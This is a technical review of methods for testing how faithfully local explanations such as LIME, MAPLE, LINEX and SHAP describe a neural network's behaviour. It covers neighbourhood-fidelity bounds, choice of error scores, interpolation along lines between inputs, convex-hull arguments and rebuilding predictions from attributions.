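To make explanations that do well on this score, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues fit a linear formula at each source to a shared sample of m real inputs, with more weight on the inputs close to the source. MAPLE also reuses one sample of real data for all its explanations. The sample is finite, so these methods can overfit it in a way that more queries to the network won't cure. The guarantee limits how badly this can go. With high probability over the choice of the sample,

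test MNF ≤ train MNF + O(ρ · R · ln m)

Train MNF uses the m sampled inputs as targets, and test MNF averages over the whole data distribution. R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the permitted surrogates can fit random labels. For simple surrogates such as linear formulas, it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The disjointedness factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap:

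ρ = ∫ √((1/m) Σ p_i(s)²) ds

Here p_i(s) is the probability density of drawing source s near the i-th sampled input. If all the neighbourhoods are identical, ρ is 1, and if none overlap, it is √m.

Under simplifying assumptions, ρ is 1/√q if each neighbourhood covers a fraction q of the data. With m = 10,000 sampled inputs and neighbourhoods that each cover 1 percent of the data, ρ is 10 and ρ/√m is 0.1. Each neighbourhood then contains 100 inputs, and 0.1 is the usual scale of error for a fit to that many inputs, since it equals 1/√100. If each neighbourhood covers only 0.01 percent of the data, it contains one input, and ρ/√m rises to 1. The logarithm multiplies these figures by about 9, so the bound is better for understanding how the width affects generalization than for calculating the error.

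Narrow neighbourhoods make train MNF small, because a linear formula can fit almost anything over a short enough range. But few sampled inputs fall into each one, so the fit may not carry over to new inputs. Wide neighbourhoods contain more inputs, so the fit generalizes better, but a linear formula may not fit them well.

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues checked this on neural networks trained on several regression datasets. They divided each original test set in half, fitted the explanations on one half and tested them on the other. As they widened the neighbourhoods, the train error rose steadily, but the test error fell over part of the range. The gap between the two shrank on most datasets. A user who chose the width with the lowest train error would therefore always choose the narrowest, even when a wider one gave a lower test error.

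The guarantee applies to the average over many explanations, so one patient's explanation can still be badly wrong. It also assumes that the network and the neighbourhoods were fixed using separate data. For images and other inputs with many features, neighbourhoods of practical size may hardly overlap, and the bound then guarantees almost nothing.

### The explained input against its neighbours

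Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, report scores of both kinds for the same explanations. Infidelity is the mean absolute error of each explanation at its own input. Generalized infidelity is the mean absolute error at a real test input when the explanations come from nearby test inputs:

GI = average over t, and over the neighbours s of t, of |f(t) − g_s(t)|

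The LINEX method resamples the perturbations to make two versions of the neighbourhood and fits a linear formula that has to suit both. Under certain assumptions, it provably gives a feature a coefficient of zero if the feature's coefficients in the two versions have opposite signs. If the signs match, the feature gets the smaller of the two coefficients. These conservative coefficients should make an explanation more likely to hold for nearby inputs.

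The table gives some of their results, averaged over five kernel widths. MeLIME is a variant of LIME that generates realistic neighbours, and MEPS is a survey of medical spending.

| Dataset | Method | Error at the explained input | Error with neighbours' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | LIME | 0.015 | 0.132 |
| Iris | LINEX, random perturbations | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| Iris | MAPLE | 0.009 | 0.038 |
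| Iris | LINEX, MAPLE's neighbours | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| MEPS | LINEX, random perturbations | 0.130 | 0.164 |
| MEPS | MAPLE | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| MEPS | LINEX, MAPLE's neighbours | 0.098 | 0.094 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MeLIME | 0.001 | 0.277 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LINEX, realistic neighbours | 0.100 | 0.304 |

On Iris, LIME and LINEX are almost tied at the explained input, but LIME's error is two and a half times as large when its explanations are used for neighbours. When LINEX uses MAPLE's neighbours, it does worse than MAPLE at the explained input but better when its explanations are used for neighbours. On MEPS, MAPLE does best on both scores. MeLIME's explanations of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, have almost no error on the images they explain but are off by 0.277 on average on similar images, an error that a point-fidelity score doesn't measure.

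Applying one input's explanation to another only makes sense if both inputs have the same features. Dhurandhar and colleagues omit this score for LIME on images because each image has its own super-pixels, so a coefficient for "segment 3" of one photograph means nothing in another.

Researchers also disagree about what such scores measure. Seppäläinen and colleagues compute nearly the same quantity, the error of an explanation on the five nearest neighbours of its input, but call it instability. A high error could mean that the explanation generalizes poorly or that the network behaves differently at the neighbouring inputs.

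### Choosing the error score

Different error scores can lead to different conclusions about an explanation on the same test inputs. For classifiers, one option is to compare the surrogate's decisions with the network's. LEAF, a framework for evaluating explanations, does this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the surrogate's positive decisions that match the network's) with recall (the share of the network's positive decisions that the surrogate finds). Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022) make two objections to this in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*.

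Their first objection concerns inputs near the decision boundary. If the network gives a probability of 0.51 and the surrogate gives 0.49, the two nearly agree, but a threshold of 0.5 gives them different decisions, which count as an error in F1. The second concerns neighbourhoods in which nearly every input gets the same decision. Suppose the network approves 99 of 100 perturbed loan applications and the surrogate approves all 100. F1 is 0.995 if approval is the positive class and 0 if denial is. Neither number is very informative about the explanation, which missed the one rejection.

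REVEL compares the probabilities instead:

local fidelity = average over z of 1 − |f(z) − g(z)| / C

where f(z) and g(z) are lists of class probabilities and C is the largest possible distance between two such lists. In the boundary example, this gives 0.98. Sevillano-García and colleagues write that their score has no problem with unbalanced neighbourhoods, but it seems to have a milder form of the same problem. If the network's probability for one of two classes varies evenly between 0.9 and 1, a surrogate that always outputs 0.95 scores 0.975, although its R² is 0. Their own experiments with image networks show the influence of the neighbourhood. LIME's score rose when they divided the images into more patches, which they attribute partly to the perturbed images lying closer to the originals.

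Whether to compare probabilities or decisions depends on what the explanation predicts. A rule that ends in "deny" predicts a decision, so the tester should count how often the rule and the network agree on decisions, and report this separately for approvals and denials. This count captures the difference between 0.51 and 0.49, which matters to an applicant who gets a loan at one and is refused at the other. For a linear formula that predicts probabilities, R² or squared error is more suitable.

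Some explanations claim only how much the output will change. Shanklin and colleagues give the formula for a measure by Yeh and others that tests this claim directly:

infidelity = E[(φ · I − (f(x0) − f(x0 − I)))²]

φ is the list of attributions, I is the amount subtracted from the input, and φ · I is the predicted drop in the output. Despite the shared name, this isn't the infidelity that Dhurandhar and colleagues use. For the |x| network on [0, 2], the surrogate g(x) = x + 0.5 has a neighbourhood fidelity of 0.25 because its outputs are all too high by 0.5. Its infidelity is zero, because it gets every change right. A user who only reads the attributions would lose nothing from the wrong constant.

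In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) compare fidelity with relevance error, their term for how much the network's output varies among inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent to x0. For example, an explanation might attribute a loan approval to an income of at least 65,000 and a low debt ratio. A relevance error of 0.02 would mean that the network rejects 2 percent of the applicants who meet both conditions. Koriche and colleagues require their linear explanations to match the network exactly at x0. LIME does not, which sometimes gave it a lower average error over the neighbourhood, but their explanations consistently had lower relevance errors.

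### Artificial perturbations or real data

Perturbing features independently can produce inputs that the network would never receive in use. A network can behave differently on artificial inputs than on real data, so an explanation that matches its behavior on one may not match it on the other. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes that models often give invalid outputs on perturbed inputs. It also shows how explanations can become biased when a model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often it is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites evidence that an attribution can appear faithful merely because unrealistic inputs degrade the model's performance.

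Li, Nagarajan and colleagues give an example in which artificial inputs lead to the wrong explanation. The network computes f(x) = x₁ − βx₁x₂², but x₂ is zero in all the real data, so on real inputs the output is simply x₁. If the neighbourhood is a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1 for both features, the best coefficient for x₁ is 1 − β. With β = 10, that is −9. The two candidate explanations compare as follows, with x₁ also following a standard normal distribution in the real data:

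| Explanation | R² on perturbations | R² on real inputs |
|---|---|---|
| g(x) = −9x₁ | 0.29 | −99 |
| g(x) = x₁ | −0.07 | 1 |

The explanation that gets the direction wrong for every real input has the highest neighbourhood fidelity. Narrower perturbations would reduce this problem. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the coefficient is 0.9.

The results for LINEX support the same conclusion. Using MAPLE's real neighbours instead of random perturbations, with the same fitting method, reduced the error with borrowed explanations from 0.052 to 0.020 on Iris and from 0.164 to 0.094 on MEPS. As one would expect, explanations fitted to real data did better on other real data.

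Artificial inputs are useful because they can separate features that always vary together in real data. If the network uses only one of two such features, testing on real inputs can't show which one, but changing one feature while holding the other fixed can. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues accept that being unable to distinguish such features is a limitation of their score, and say that MNF isn't meant to find what the network uses for its decisions.

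Real data can also be scarce where an explanation matters most. A dataset may contain few patients similar to one with a rare disease, so an explanation fitted to real inputs will mostly reflect how the network treats more common cases. Artificial perturbations of that patient's data can stay close to the original, but some may describe patients who could not exist.

A compromise is to generate perturbations with a second model that has learned what real inputs look like. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that someone then has to verify that model too. Such a model also tends to keep correlated features together, which gives up some of the advantage of artificial inputs. If resources allow, a tester can score the explanation on both real inputs and perturbations and report the two results separately. The score on real inputs should count for more when the claim is about how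 the network treats actual applicants. Testing a claim about what would happen if only one applicant's income changed requires perturbations, even if no such applicant exists.

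## Testing on interpolated inputs

Averages of real inputs are artificial, but less arbitrary than random perturbations. An average of two loan applicants has an age and an income between theirs, so none of its values is more extreme than those in the data. Testing on averages shows whether an explanation that works on known inputs also works between them.

The interpolation tests described here all blend inputs, but they differ in which inputs they blend and in what proportions. There is no single standard procedure. "Interpolation" has other meanings too. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) interpolates between nearby explanations instead of inputs, and researchers also say that a network "interpolates" its training data when it fits the data with no error.

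### Lines and mixtures

The simplest design uses points on the straight line from the explained input x0 to another real input x1:

x(t) = (1 − t)x0 + t·x1, with t between 0 and 1

Suppose x0 is a 30-year-old with an income of 40,000 and x1 is a 50-year-old with an income of 80,000. At t = 0.25 the test input is a 35-year-old with an income of 50,000.

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) uses lines between inputs to train a network that produces its own explanations. For each input, the network produces a list of coefficients and applies them to the features to get its prediction. These coefficients can fail as an explanation in the same way a post-hoc explanation can, even though the network uses them to compute its output. Suppose the network's output is x₁ + 3x₂ everywhere. At the input (2, 4)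 the output is 14, and the coefficients 7 and 0 also give 14, so a test at that input alone can't reject them. Along the line from (2, 4) to (4, 2), the network's output falls from 14 to 10, while the formula with coefficients 7 and 0 rises from 14 to 28.

Hammer and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training. They pick a real neighbour of the same class (or with a similar target), draw several values of t at random, and average the squared gap between the formula's prediction and the network's output at each x(t). In a simulation with two features, the true effects at one test input were 0.67 and 0.90. The network's estimated effects were almost zero without the penalty and 0.66 and 0.91 with it, while its predictions were about as accurate either way. Penalising disagreement along lines can therefore move coefficients towards the right slopes, at least for a smooth function of two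 features.

A second design mixes several inputs at once:

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_k x_k, where the weights α are non-negative and sum to 1

In *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) use mixtures of this kind as extra training data for image classifiers. Mixtures can reach inputs that are not on a line between two known ones, but they cluster near the middle of the data. If the tester draws the k inputs independently and treats every combination of weights as equally likely, each feature's variance in the mixtures is 2/(k + 1) times its variance in the data. This ratio is 0.67 for two inputs but 0.18 for ten, so ten-way mixtures reveal little about unusual cases. It is also harder to see where an explanation starts to fail, because these mixtures have no single t to plot the error against.

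Some attribution methods blend an input with a reference in a different proportion for each feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes these methods with a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each feature comes from the input. A mask can combine one applicant's age with another's income, and the result may not be a weighted average of the two applicants.

### A protocol for lines

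A line test could run as follows:

1. Fit the surrogate g and make no further changes to it.
2. Choose the endpoints x1 from held-out real inputs, and report how you chose them. Near neighbours test a local claim, while inputs with the opposite decision force the line to cross a decision boundary.
3. Choose the values of t, such as 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 1.
4. Query the network at each x(t) and record the error with its sign, e(t) = g(x(t)) − f(x(t)).
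5. Repeat for many endpoints. At each t, report the average absolute error and the largest one. For each line, report where the largest error occurs.
6. Do the same for a "surrogate" that always outputs f(x0), to see how much the explanation adds.

The error at t = 0 deserves separate attention because users read the explanation as a description of x0. Koriche and colleagues found that giving a surrogate more features doesn't make up for a mismatch at x0 and may make the explanation worse.

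If g is a linear formula in the same features, its value changes at a constant rate along the line, and the error splits into two parts:

e(t) = [(1 − t)e(0) + t·e(1)] + [(1 − t)f(x0) + t·f(x1) − f(x(t))]

The first bracket depends only on the errors at the two real inputs. The second is the gap between the network's output and the straight line joining its outputs at the two ends, so it doesn't depend on g. For a linear surrogate, the points in between therefore add information only about how far the network departs from that line. Two linear surrogates with the same errors at both ends have the same error at every t, whereas trees and splines can agree at both ends and differ in the middle.

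### What a grid of points can miss

Testing only selected values of t can miss errors between them. For ReLU networks, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows how to calculate the exact points on a line where the network's slope changes. The network is linear between consecutive points. If the surrogate is also linear there, the largest absolute error occurs at one of these points or at an end of the line segment being tested, so checking them is enough.

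One example is a small network that scores loan applications. The inputs are interpolated along a line from an applicant aged 20 with an income of $30,000 to one aged 30 with an income of $50,000. The approval score stays at 0 for the first third of the line and then rises steadily to 2. A local explanation at the start of the line would give age and income no effect, which is correct up to about age 23 and increasingly wrong after that.

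Sotoudeh and Thakur also examined a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Along one line of inputs, the exact calculation found a stretch where the network advised a strong left turn, surrounded by inputs where it advised a weak one. None of the sampled points fell in that stretch. Sampling also caused errors in Integrated Gradients, which averages the network's slopes along a line. On three image classifiers, the usual number of samples gave attributions that were off by 25 to 45 percent on average.

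The exact method often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. But it needs the network's weights, so a tester who can only submit queries has to use a grid, preferably with finer spacing where the error changes quickly. Even an exact result covers only the line, and proving a bound for a whole region is much harder.

### Interpolation and the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of inputs is the set of all weighted averages of those inputs, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For two inputs it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a common definition under which a new input counts as interpolation if it lies in the hull of the known inputs and extrapolation if it doesn't.

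*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides inputs that aren't blends of known inputs into two kinds. If the known inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the input (0.5, 0.5) is interpolation because it is a blend of them. The input (2, 2) is extrapolation because it lies on the same line but beyond the known inputs. The input (1, 0) is off the line, which the paper calls hyperpolation. In every blend of the two known inputs, both features have the same value, so an interpolation test can't separate features that always change together.

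In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) checks whether an input x is in the hull by looking for a flat surface that separates x from all the known inputs. For example, a new patient is outside the hull if some weighted sum of the features is higher for that patient than for every known patient. With hundreds of features instead of 3, there are so many ways to weight them that almost every new patient has the highest sum under at least one.

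Balestriero and colleagues argue that new points almost always fall outside the convex hull of the known points in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem about points spread uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of N known points approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N is below. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that other distributions also require exponentially many points.

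The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data. If a thousand features are all weighted sums of the same four numbers, the data has at most four dimensions in this sense. A curve that winds through 100 dimensions counts as 100-dimensional, even though one number gives the position along it.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They took the 512 numbers that a trained network computes for each image, selected some at random, and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images:

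| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These results suggest that the argument matters for tables with a few dozen columns as well as for images, although correlated columns reduce the effective dimension.

Yousefzadeh found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the convex hull of its training set. In CIFAR-10, the most distant test image was about a quarter of the hull's diameter away from the hull. These distances aren't negligible, because moving an image to the nearest point of the hull visibly changed the object it showed.

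### Bonnasse-Gahot's reply

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the point about high dimensions but argues that interpolation should be judged in a different space. If data lie on a quarter circle with one known input at each end, a new input halfway along the arc is between the two on the curve. But it isn't on the straight line that joins them, so it is outside their convex hull.

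To look for such curves in networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder on the values of the 128 units in the last hidden layer. An autoencoder is a network that compresses data to a few numbers and then reconstructs the original from them. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, compressing the layer to eight or even four numbers preserved the classifiers' accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images were inside the hull of the training images. This result applies to the compressed version of the layer, not to the 128 units themselves.

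Yousefzadeh had checked a 64-dimensional layer of another network, found all the test images outside the hull there too, and took this as evidence against a low-dimensional space in which networks interpolate. But that check used the layer's own coordinates, in which interpolation along a curved low-dimensional structure would still look like extrapolation. The results seem compatible, and the dispute is mostly about which space to use when defining "interpolation".

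The input space is usually the relevant one for testing explanations, because the explanation is about input features and the tester blends those features. A blend of inputs always lies inside their convex hull in that space. However, *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) points out that a point can be interpolation in the input space and extrapolation in the space of features that the network computes, so a blend may still be unlike the training data in those computed features.

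Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training data predicted a classifier's accuracy better than being inside the hull did. Testers should therefore record each blend's distance from the nearest real input, and not treat everything inside the hull as equally safe.

### Held-out and interpolated sets test different things

Blends of the known inputs all lie inside the convex hull of those inputs, but when there are many features, almost all ordinary held-out inputs lie outside it. The two test sets hardly overlap, so a score on one can't be used to estimate the score on the other.

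Suppose the data have 100 independent, normally distributed features, each with a variance of 1. A typical input is about 10 units from the mean, and few are closer than 8.5. The midpoint of two such inputs is typically about 7 units from the mean, where real inputs almost never occur. Suppose also that a model outputs 1 for inputs more than 8.5 units from the mean and 0 for the rest. A surrogate that always outputs 1 would match the model on nearly every held-out input but on almost none of the midpoints.

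Held-out inputs represent actual cases, while interpolated inputs test whether the explanation also holds as one case gradually turns into another. This matters when a user asks how an applicant's score would change if their finances slowly became more like someone else's.

With few features and many records, most held-out inputs will be inside the hull. The two tests can still differ because blends are more common near the centre of the data and can fall in gaps between groups, where there are no real inputs.

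### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also use a line in their proof that a surrogate too simple to match the network everywhere must fail in some neighbourhood.

Let ℓ(g, x) be the loss of surrogate g at input x, such as the absolute error, and let G be the set of permitted surrogates. Define

d(f, G) = min over g ∈ G of [max over x of ℓ(g, x)]

The quantity d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case loss that any surrogate in the permitted set G can achieve over the whole input space. The theorem states that if an explanation g* in G has a loss of at most ε throughout some neighbourhood of x0, then there is another neighbourhood of x0 in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G).

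The proof has four steps:

1. Find the input where g* has its largest loss, and call it x_adv.
2. Let the second neighbourhood be the uniform distribution on the line from x0 to x_adv.
3. This line includes x_adv, so the largest loss on it equals the largest loss of g* anywhere.
4. g* is one of the surrogates in G, so its largest loss can't be smaller than d(f, G), which is the minimum over all of them.

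The argument does not depend on ε, so a better fit on the first neighbourhood does not prevent the failure. It does not depend on the line either, because it holds for any neighbourhood that contains x_adv. The line is useful because it connects the failure to x0 and lets a tester see where the failure begins.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the largest loss, so the explanation could be nearly perfect on average over the failing neighbourhood. If the network belongs to G, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. It also doesn't show how to find x_adv, which could be far from any input the user cares about.

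Han and colleagues tested explanation methods on their life-expectancy network by changing the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely affect the output. The best methods were LIME and the others that multiply the input when these features were set to zero, but SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients when random noise was added.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a different kind of limit in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if learning it in addition to the prediction at x0 reduces the complexity of the set of functions the network might be. If all we know is that the network is differentiable, its gradient at x0 is not informative, because the function could do almost anything a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the network's slopes and curvature are small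 enough. It can also be made informative by guaranteeing that the explanation holds throughout a region around x0. A line test can't provide this guarantee, but it can disprove it by finding a point in the region where the explanation fails.

### The line test on |x|

The network for |x| on [−2, 2] illustrates the theorem. Let G be the set of all linear formulas with a constant term, let the loss be the absolute error, and let x0 = 1 with the explanation g(x) = x.

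The best linear formula is the constant 1, which is off by exactly 1 at −2, 0 and 2 and by less or nothing elsewhere. No other formula has a smaller worst error. To be within 1 of the network at x = 0, where the output is 0, a formula's constant must be below 1. Its values at −2 and 2 then average less than 1, while the network outputs 2 at both, so the formula is off by more than 1 at one of them. Therefore d(f, G) = 1. (Han and colleagues use linear formulas without a constant, for which it would be 2.)

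The explanation g(x) = x has its largest error at −2, where it is off by 4, compared with the error of 1 that the theorem guarantees. This point is the end of the line from 1 to −2, which is the failing neighbourhood in the proof.

A tester wouldn't normally know the worst input in advance. Suppose the other real input is x1 = −1, so that x(t) = 1 − 2t. The table compares g(x) = x with the constant formula g(x) = 1:

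| t | x(t) | Network | Error of g(x) = x | Error of g(x) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A test at the midpoint alone would give g(x) = x a perfect score, although it is off by 2 at the end of the line. In the formula for e(t), the errors at the two ends contribute −1 at the midpoint and the network's bend contributes +1, so they cancel. The constant formula's errors appear only at points between the two real inputs, so a test at those inputs alone would miss them.

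Both surrogates have a mean absolute error of 0.5 over the whole line, so the average doesn't distinguish them. The errors at each t show that g(x) = x is exactly right for the first half of the line, including the slope at x0, while the constant formula gets the slope wrong everywhere.

### Blends that resemble no real input

The average of two real photographs is often not a realistic photograph (*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2019). It usually looks like a double exposure. Similarly, in tabular data, a blend of a smoker and a non-smoker might have a smoking status of 0.4, a value that no real person has.

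Such blends can make a good explanation fail the test. Suppose a network's risk score is 0.2 for non-smokers (coded 0) and 0.6 for smokers (coded 1), and rises in a straight line between the two codes. A tree that predicts 0.2 below 0.5 and 0.6 above it matches the network for every possible patient. But at 0.4 the network outputs 0.36 and the tree predicts 0.2. The line test counts this as an error, even though no patient can have a value of 0.4. A linear surrogate would pass, so the test would also favour linear surrogates over trees for no good reason. To avoid this, the tester can choose endpoints with the same values for such features, which keeps those features fixed along each line.

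A blend of two inputs can also resemble a third class. Guo and colleagues show that averaging a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can produce something like an 8, which they call manifold intrusion (the manifold is the set of valid inputs). This is a problem when training on blends because the image that looks like an 8 is labeled half "1" and half "5". The label doesn't matter when testing an explanation, since the network supplies the output. But the test then measures how the network treats an 8, which an explanation of a 1 may not be meant to cover.

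It's unclear how common intrusion is. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured how close blended images came to real images of other classes in the network's feature space. The distances were nearly the same for five blending methods, possibly because real data fill so little of that space that most blends land in the gaps. For text, *inversedMixup* (2026) turned blended sentences back into words, checked them by hand, and found that intrusion was widespread whatever the proportions of the blend.

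One remedy is to blend only inputs that are close together, as *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) does for training data. Hammer and colleagues similarly blend neighbours of the same class. The lines between the blended inputs are short, so the test can support only a local claim.

A tester could also keep the long lines but measure how realistic each point is. *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (2018) evaluates autoencoders using the average distance between interpolated points and real data. A tester could plot each point's distance from real data next to e(t). A large error at a point close to real data is strong evidence against the explanation. If errors appear only far from any real input, they may reflect behaviour that training never constrained.

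A generative model can replace the straight line with a more realistic path. The 2019 method encodes both images as short lists of numbers, blends the lists, and has the generator turn each blend back into an image. These images look more natural if the generator is good, but they are not weighted averages of the two originals, so they may fall outside the hull.

Mayne and colleagues test language models' explanations of their own answers on real questions from the dataset rather than artificial inputs. They choose questions that differ from the original in only a few features. This keeps every test input plausible and lets several features change at once. However, there is no continuous path between the questions, so the test can't locate the point where an explanation stops working.

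## Rebuilding the network's predictions from an explanation

Held-out and interpolation tests compare an explanation's predictions with the network's, so the explanation must be able to make predictions. A linear formula or a tree can, but many explanations are only lists of attributions. If an explanation gives one loan applicant's income an attribution of 0.2 and their age −0.1, a tester can't use those numbers alone to predict the network's output for an applicant with a different income and age. The tester first has to turn the attributions into a function, and a bad way of doing this can produce a score that doesn't depend on the attributions at all.

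### From attributions to curves

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer build such a function by addition and apply this approach to four explanation methods. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) already give a curve for each feature. For partial dependence, the user sets a feature to a value v in every row of the data, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for many values of v traces the curve. ALE adds up the changes in the prediction across narrow intervals of the feature, which avoids querying the model on unlikely combinations of features.

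LIME and SHAP (the family of methods that estimate Shapley values) give attributions instead. LIME's coefficient is a slope, so Selbæk and Hammer first multiply it by the difference between the feature's value and its average, which turns it into a contribution. The remaining steps are the same for both methods:

1. Compute attributions for a sample of training inputs.
2. For each feature, sort these inputs by the feature's value into 20 bins of about equal size. Average the feature values and the attributions within each bin.
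3. Join the averages with straight lines, and keep the curve flat beyond the outermost bins. Shift it so that its average over the training inputs is zero.
4. To predict at a new input, read each feature's curve at that input's value and add the readings to the model's average output:

g(x) = average output + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_p(x_p)

5. Compute R² between g and the model's outputs on a held-out split.

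The network for |x| has a single feature, so the Shapley value at each input is the output minus the average output. With training inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the average is 1.2 and the attributions are 0.8, −0.2, −1.2, −0.2 and 0.8. If each input has its own bin, the curve at x = 1.5 lies halfway between −0.2 and 0.8, at 0.3. The prediction is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, which matches the network's output. At x = 3 the curve stays at 0.8, so the prediction is 2, but the network outputs 3.

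### Why the curves get equal weight

Selbæk and Hammer sum the curves with a weight of 1 each instead of feeding their values into a flexible model. A flexible model could learn interactions missing from the explanation or correct a badly estimated curve, so its accuracy would partly measure the model's own ability.

For partial dependence, there is also a mathematical reason. If the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation of the model, meaning that no other sum of one-feature functions has a smaller mean squared error. The proof idea is short:

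1. With independent features, fixing feature j at v and averaging over the other features gives the same result as averaging over the real inputs where feature j equals v. The partial dependence curve is therefore the model's average output at each value of the feature.
2. Let g be the average output plus all the curves, and let h = f − g be what remains of the model. At any value of any single feature, h averages to zero, because g already contains that feature's average effect.
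3. So h is uncorrelated with every function of one feature, and with every sum of such functions.
4. For any additive function a, the error therefore splits into two parts:

E[(f − a)²] = E[(g − a)²] + E[h²]

The second part doesn't depend on a, and the first is zero when a = g. The remaining error, E[h²], comes entirely from interactions between features. Giving the curves different weights can't reduce it, because the result is still a sum of one-feature functions. If fitted weights improve the score by more than sampling noise, the likely causes are dependent features or curves with the wrong scale.

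The model f(x) = x₁x₂ shows the effect of dependence between features. Let both features follow a standard normal distribution. Fixing x₁ and averaging over x₂ gives zero, so both partial dependence curves are flat and R² is 0. If the features are independent, no additive function can do better. If their correlation is 0.8, however, they usually have the same sign and a similar size, so their product behaves much like a square. The partial dependence curves are still flat because they ignore the correlation. Shapley values use the actual product at each real input, and binning them gives a curve of 0.4(x₁² − 1) for x₁ and the same shape for x₂. The sum of these curves has an R² of 0.92.

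The independent case also shows that the procedure can give correct attributions a low score. Each feature's Shapley value is then x₁x₂/2, so the two values add up to the exact output at every input. But binning by one feature averages them to zero, so SHAP gets an R² of 0.

### Results on real and synthetic data

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real tabular datasets and 9 synthetic designs in which they controlled the correlations and interactions. On each, they trained a random forest, a gradient-boosted ensemble, a support vector machine and a multilayer perceptron, which is an ordinary neural network. They repeated this on 20 random splits, each time holding out a quarter of the data.

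The table gives the average R² against the models' outputs on the real datasets. For the last column, the values along each curve were shuffled, which keeps the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values.

| Method | Weights of 1 | Fitted weights | Weights of 1, shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
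| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

All four methods did worse than a constant after shuffling, so the scores in the first column depend on the shapes of the curves. LIME's score fell the least because its ridge penalty flattens the curves, and adding up flat curves is close to predicting the average, whether or not the curves are right.

LIME gained the most from fitted weights, so much of its shortfall was due to scale. Scale also explains much of SHAP's lead over partial dependence, which fell from 0.096 to 0.018 with fitted weights. The curves from these two methods seem to have similar shapes, so either works about as well for someone who only wants to know where an effect rises or falls.

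SHAP scored slightly below partial dependence on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. This agrees with the proof that partial dependence is optimal when features are independent. On the real data, SHAP scored higher than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets. Of the scores from the other three methods, 48 percent beat partial dependence, which would be impossible if it were the best additive summary of those models.

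Selbæk and Hammer estimate from the synthetic designs that keeping the weights at 1 lowers R² by only 1 to 2 percent at the correlations typical of tabular data. On their real datasets, however, fitting the weights raised the score of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, an increase of 15 percent, so dependence between features or poor scaling appears to matter more in practice than they suggest.

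Neural networks may be especially prone to this problem. In the synthetic design with a correlation of 0.85, partial dependence had an R² of about 0.9 for the two tree ensembles but 0.541 for the neural network. Using fitted weights raised the network's R² to about 0.81. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the network did worse because partial dependence queries the models on combinations of features that hardly ever occur, where a network can extrapolate to extreme values but a tree ensemble's outputs stay within the range of its leaves. They didn't test this explanation. They also removed one real dataset because partial dependence did so badly on its support vector machine that this result dominated the averages. Their theory predicts this kind of failure, as they acknowledge, so the reported average for partial dependence is probably too favourable.

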